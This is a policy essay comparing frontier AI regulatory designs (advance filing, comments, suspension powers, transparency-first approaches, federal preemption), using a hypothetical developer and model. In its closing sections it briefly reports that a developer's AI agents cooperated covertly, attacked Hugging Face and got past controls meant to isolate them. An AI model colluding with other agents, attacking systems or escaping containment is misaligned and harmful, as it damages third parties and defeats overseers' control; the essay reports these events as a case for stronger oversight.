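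These findings are an imperfect guide to AI safety. Officials can compare an insurer's rate with claims a few years later, and the insurer can refund customers if the rate was too high. A threshold meant to prevent a rare catastrophe has no equivalent record, and a refund can't correct a mistake. The regulators' incentives also differ. Insurance officials usually face public pressure to keep prices down, but insurers may stop selling policies if officials hold prices too low. An AI regulator that is too strict delays a useful product.

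Outside events also make it hard to isolate the effect of a filing rule. The state case studies in NCOIL's *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets* (2025) cover wildfires in California and litigation in Florida, both of which would have hurt insurers under any system. Loss ratios measure prices, so an AI regulator can't learn from any of this research whether reviewers find more mistakes in a document when they read it in advance.

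### What combinations change

The EU already combines an endorsed code, filing, private comments and formal powers. The European Commission said the AI Office would, if anything, hold more compliance dialogues once those powers took effect.

A legislature could build a similar combination around release. It could require Acme to file its framework and Heron's test results 60 days in advance, give the regulator 30 days to comment, and let the regulator suspend the release while a serious comment remained unresolved. For a launch on 1 June 2027, Acme would file by 2 April and receive comments by 2 May, which would leave it a month to rewrite the threshold. Reviewers would get the evidence from the filing, Acme would learn from the comments what was wrong, and the threat of suspension would give it a reason to fix the problem. If the regulator did nothing, Acme could still release Heron on time.

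The result depends on the grounds for suspension. If officials could suspend only for an imminent catastrophe, as in the FRONTIER Act, a comment would put little pressure on Acme to change its framework, though it would still help officials prove the danger quickly once they had Heron's test results. If they could suspend for any unresolved comment, the arrangement would be very close to full approval for every developer that received a comment.

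Combining the designs could also save a lot of work. Suppose officials spend 20 hours on each of 20 reports, exchange comments on five of them for 300 hours each, and investigate one for 3,000 hours. That would take 4,900 hours, or about three people, whereas investigating every model would take 37.5 people. Tips can help officials choose which models to examine more closely. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other developers' models.

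These savings depend on reviewers spotting problems in the first reading. A reviewer would probably notice the flaw in Acme's threshold within 20 hours, because it is in the wording. A biology test with badly chosen questions could easily look sound in a summary and never reach the second stage. Choosing one extra model at random for a full investigation would require almost two more people and would give every developer some reason to expect an investigation.

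Some measures work against each other when combined. A safe harbour for companies that follow an endorsed code would weaken later comments. A federal emergency power would add less protection if the same law stopped states from using their own powers.

Insurance regulation offers another way to decide which filings to scrutinise most closely. Milliman (2024) describes an Illinois proposal, modelled partly on California's system, that would combine prior approval with a public hearing if a consumer group requested one or if an insurer wanted to raise personal rates by more than 7%. An AI law could similarly require a hearing when a change to a framework weakened a threshold or when qualified outsiders asked for one, while letting most changes take effect on filing. A biologist who had noticed Acme's wording could then force the company to defend it. But hearings can be slow, as applicants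 for nuclear construction permits found in 1973.

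## The argument over transparency first

The designs that give officials the most leverage also need reviewers who can judge a biology test, and governments employ few of them. Some policymakers therefore want to begin with disclosure and add stronger powers once regulators know more. Their argument has four premises:

1. Regulators know too little about frontier AI to set good standards.
2. Disclosure will teach them what they need to know.
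3. Publicity and liability will restrain developers in the meantime.
4. Legislatures can add stronger powers before it is too late.

The best-known version came from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a study of frontier AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that companies publish information about their systems and that others verify it, an approach it called "trust but verify". It took no position on any particular bill.

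Anthropic made a narrower proposal in July 2025, which would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared. Anthropic presented it as an interim step while industry and governments worked out safety standards, which it thought could take months or years. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took a similar view in October 2026 in *Regulating the Frontier*, which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

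### Premise 1: regulators know too little to set standards

Bommasani and colleagues found no rigorous science of AI evaluation and "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They also warned that early choices about governance are hard to undo. *Trust but Verify* calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also one of the California report's two lead writers.

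Critics reply that companies are nearly as ignorant but still decide whether to release each model, so they are already setting a standard. A September 2026 letter to the Senate from a coalition of advocacy groups, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Congress to let the government set binding standards. An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It would copy the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

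Those scales use better measurements than are available for AI. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can check. Nobody can measure with similar confidence how well a model can help a novice make a weapon. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* rejects drug-style approval partly for this reason.

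The premise is stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. Officials may not know where to set a biological-weapons threshold, but they need no new science to stop a developer from ignoring, as Acme does, help that rival models already give. They could also require a stated level of security for model weights.

Limited knowledge also makes disclosure harder. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June blueprint and lists comparable transparency reports among the requirements that depend on methods nobody has developed yet. If two developers test for biological risk in different ways, a regulator could read both reports and still not know which model is more dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish, so even their approach requires setting some standards at the start.

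### Premise 2: disclosure will teach them

Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules chosen partly for the evidence they will produce. *Radical Optionality*, an online policy agenda, supports reporting requirements because they would let officials build expertise in collecting and analysing information about frontier systems.

The main objection is that companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what the AI Act covers may partly explain this. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside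 the state's reporting rule.

Defenders can answer that these are drafting faults, which legislatures can fix. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for more than companies' own publications, including protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release. But legislators removed much of the verification. According to CSIS, California amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then dropped the requirement from the final text, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

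The first eleven months of SB 53 favor the critics in this argument. Outside investigators, who needed OpenAI's permission, uncovered much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face. California did learn that it needed wider incident reporting, but apparently because its rule had missed a major incident, not because of anything developers filed. Officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries than outsiders can see.

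Acme's case shows why it matters what developers disclose. A careful reader of its published framework would see that its biological-weapons threshold is unreachable. But to write a better threshold, a regulator would need to know what models like Heron can do and how Acme tested them.

### Premise 3: publicity and liability will restrain developers meanwhile

Bommasani and colleagues say greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Customers might prefer the safer developer, for example, and journalists can report a broken promise. The American Enterprise Institute also says mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence that public assurances about safety can have legal consequences, although the state sued only in November and relied on older laws.

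The critics reply that nobody has to act on a disclosure. GovAI's commentators could not make Anthropic explain why it had removed nuclear risks from its policy, let alone restore them. The coalition adds in its letter that outsiders have no meaningful insight into whether companies keep their commitments.

Liability also works less well without standards. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, courts are less certain who is liable when there are no agreed safeguards to compare a company's conduct with. This is awkward for the transparency-first argument, because its third premise relies on courts to judge what regulators, according to its first premise, cannot yet define. The same paper warns that legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail.

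A legislature could strengthen these restraints without requiring advance approval. In September, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The same month, Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reported a separate disclosure measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

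A duty of care would give courts a standard to apply, but they would still have to decide what is reasonable. New York avoided that difficulty by dropping its ban on unreasonable risk. Courts also award damages only after the harm is done. No developer could compensate the victims of a severe epidemic, so the prospect of a lawsuit is a weak restraint on the risks that frameworks are meant to address.

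### Premise 4: stronger powers can follow in time

*Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says others should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve.

Disclosure has led to stronger powers before, and fairly quickly. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The first national figures came out in 1989 and showed about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollution a year. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to list 189 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to set emission standards for the industries that released them. The EPA had regulated only seven such pollutants in the previous twenty years. In its summary of the amendments, the EPA cites the 2.7 billion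 pounds as evidence of the problem. Congress had already been arguing about air pollution for most of the decade, so the figures were not the only cause.

The history of cigarette regulation supports the other side. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on every packet and barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement there. A few years later it strengthened the warning and banned broadcast advertising, but it gave no agency general power over the product. When the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The majority reasoned partly that Congress had repeatedly dealt with tobacco through laws on labelling and advertising, and so had not meant the FDA to have this power. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2009, 44 years after the first warning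 law.

The factories had to report figures that anyone could add up, whereas officials learned nothing new from a fixed warning on a packet. Safety frameworks are somewhere in between, because they contain new information, but most of it is prose, and one company's thresholds are hard to compare with another's. A complete count of incidents would be closer to the factory reports.

*Brown & Williamson* also shows a risk in drafting a mild early law, which can hinder a stronger power even if it does not mention that power.

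### Federal preemption

The cigarette law directly blocked some later rules through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. State AI laws face the same risk. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025 but dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them.

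In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a discussion draft that would have stopped states, for three years, from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could better implement the standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft takes the floor set by state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling".

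The three-year limit partly addresses Carson's argument, because Congress would have had to legislate again or let the states act again. But the draft would have ended CAISI's authorities at the same time, so if Congress deadlocked, the country could have had no federal overseer when the states regained their powers.

How much preemption matters depends on whether anyone else can raise the standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws but given the federal government a new power to block models. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state frontier laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set safety standards. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, making the critics' case that a law that preempts the states should at least create a federal regime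 "that can evolve in time".

| Proposal in 2026 | Could states set stricter rules for frontier models? | Could a federal agency raise the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June | Not on model development, for three years | CAISI would write voluntary standards |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Mostly not | Yes, through regulations on frameworks |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Mostly not | No |
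| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Yes | Yes, through binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December | Yes | Yes, through licensing |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December | Yes | It has no binding federal safety standards |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the bills in the last three entries would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. None of the bills has passed, and preemption could easily return during negotiations.

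### Would approval do more harm?

Defenders of disclosure also argue that approval would protect the largest companies, since established developers can afford a long review better than new ones can. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) cites critics who think the safety campaign is designed to sideline American companies that favour more open models. These companies would have particular reason to worry about a cautious regulator, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

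A law can reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers, as the state laws do. That protects small companies but not large ones that publish their model weights. For those large companies, the dispute is partly about whether releasing a dangerous open model should be legal. Big companies' support for a rule does not make it bad, but it is a reason to read their drafts carefully.

Approval might also keep weak standards in place. A developer could treat an approved framework as proof that it had done enough, and officials might be slow to reconsider whether it had. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government set binding adequacy standards "on a fixed cycle". This would require officials to reconsider the standards regularly, but not to make them stricter.

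The shortage of expertise is a harder problem. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of AI development at the global frontier. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) is more optimistic. It suggests that governments build on testing practices already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. It also notes that governments hold sensitive data that companies may lack. For example, officials who know how a weapon works can write a better test of whether a model helps build one.

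The US government has already moved beyond disclosure. OpenAI waited for the administration's agreement before it launched GPT-5.6 widely. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should be able to override the government's restrictions on a model. An approval law with published standards could be better for developers than informal approval.

### How positions moved in 2026

OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but its June 2026 blueprint would have let CAISI test models without the power to stop a release. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI went somewhat further in the second part of its blueprint, asking governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers and companies that host or deploy models.

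Anthropic moved further from its 2025 proposal. In June it asked Congress for a power to block dangerous deployments, though its October draft would have required officials to persuade a judge first. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for testing by the government or licensed third parties, with a power to block risky training as well as releases. In a December paper, Microsoft says government testing should now be mandatory before the release of the most advanced models.

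In August, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, also called for mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

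*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes putting federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development, much as federal staff oversee large banks and nuclear plants. They would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The proposal does not specify whether an examiner could stop a training run or a release, so it would clearly increase scrutiny but might add less leverage than it first seems to.

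The summer's attacks explain much of this movement. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the attack on Hugging Face. Many critics concluded from the summer's events that the time for learning was over.

*Regulating the Frontier* and *Trust but Verify* both came out after the attacks and still argue for starting with disclosure. An incident can show that a danger is real without showing where a threshold should be, so their argument still holds for the parts of a framework where the science is unsettled. It is much weaker for the containment of models during testing. OpenAI has said that its agents got past controls meant to isolate them, and a regulator can require better isolation and test whether it works without first collecting years of filings.

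Three bills before Congress or in draft would go well beyond disclosure. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve.

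The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, three years after SB 53 took effect. Acme could release several successors to Heron before then.
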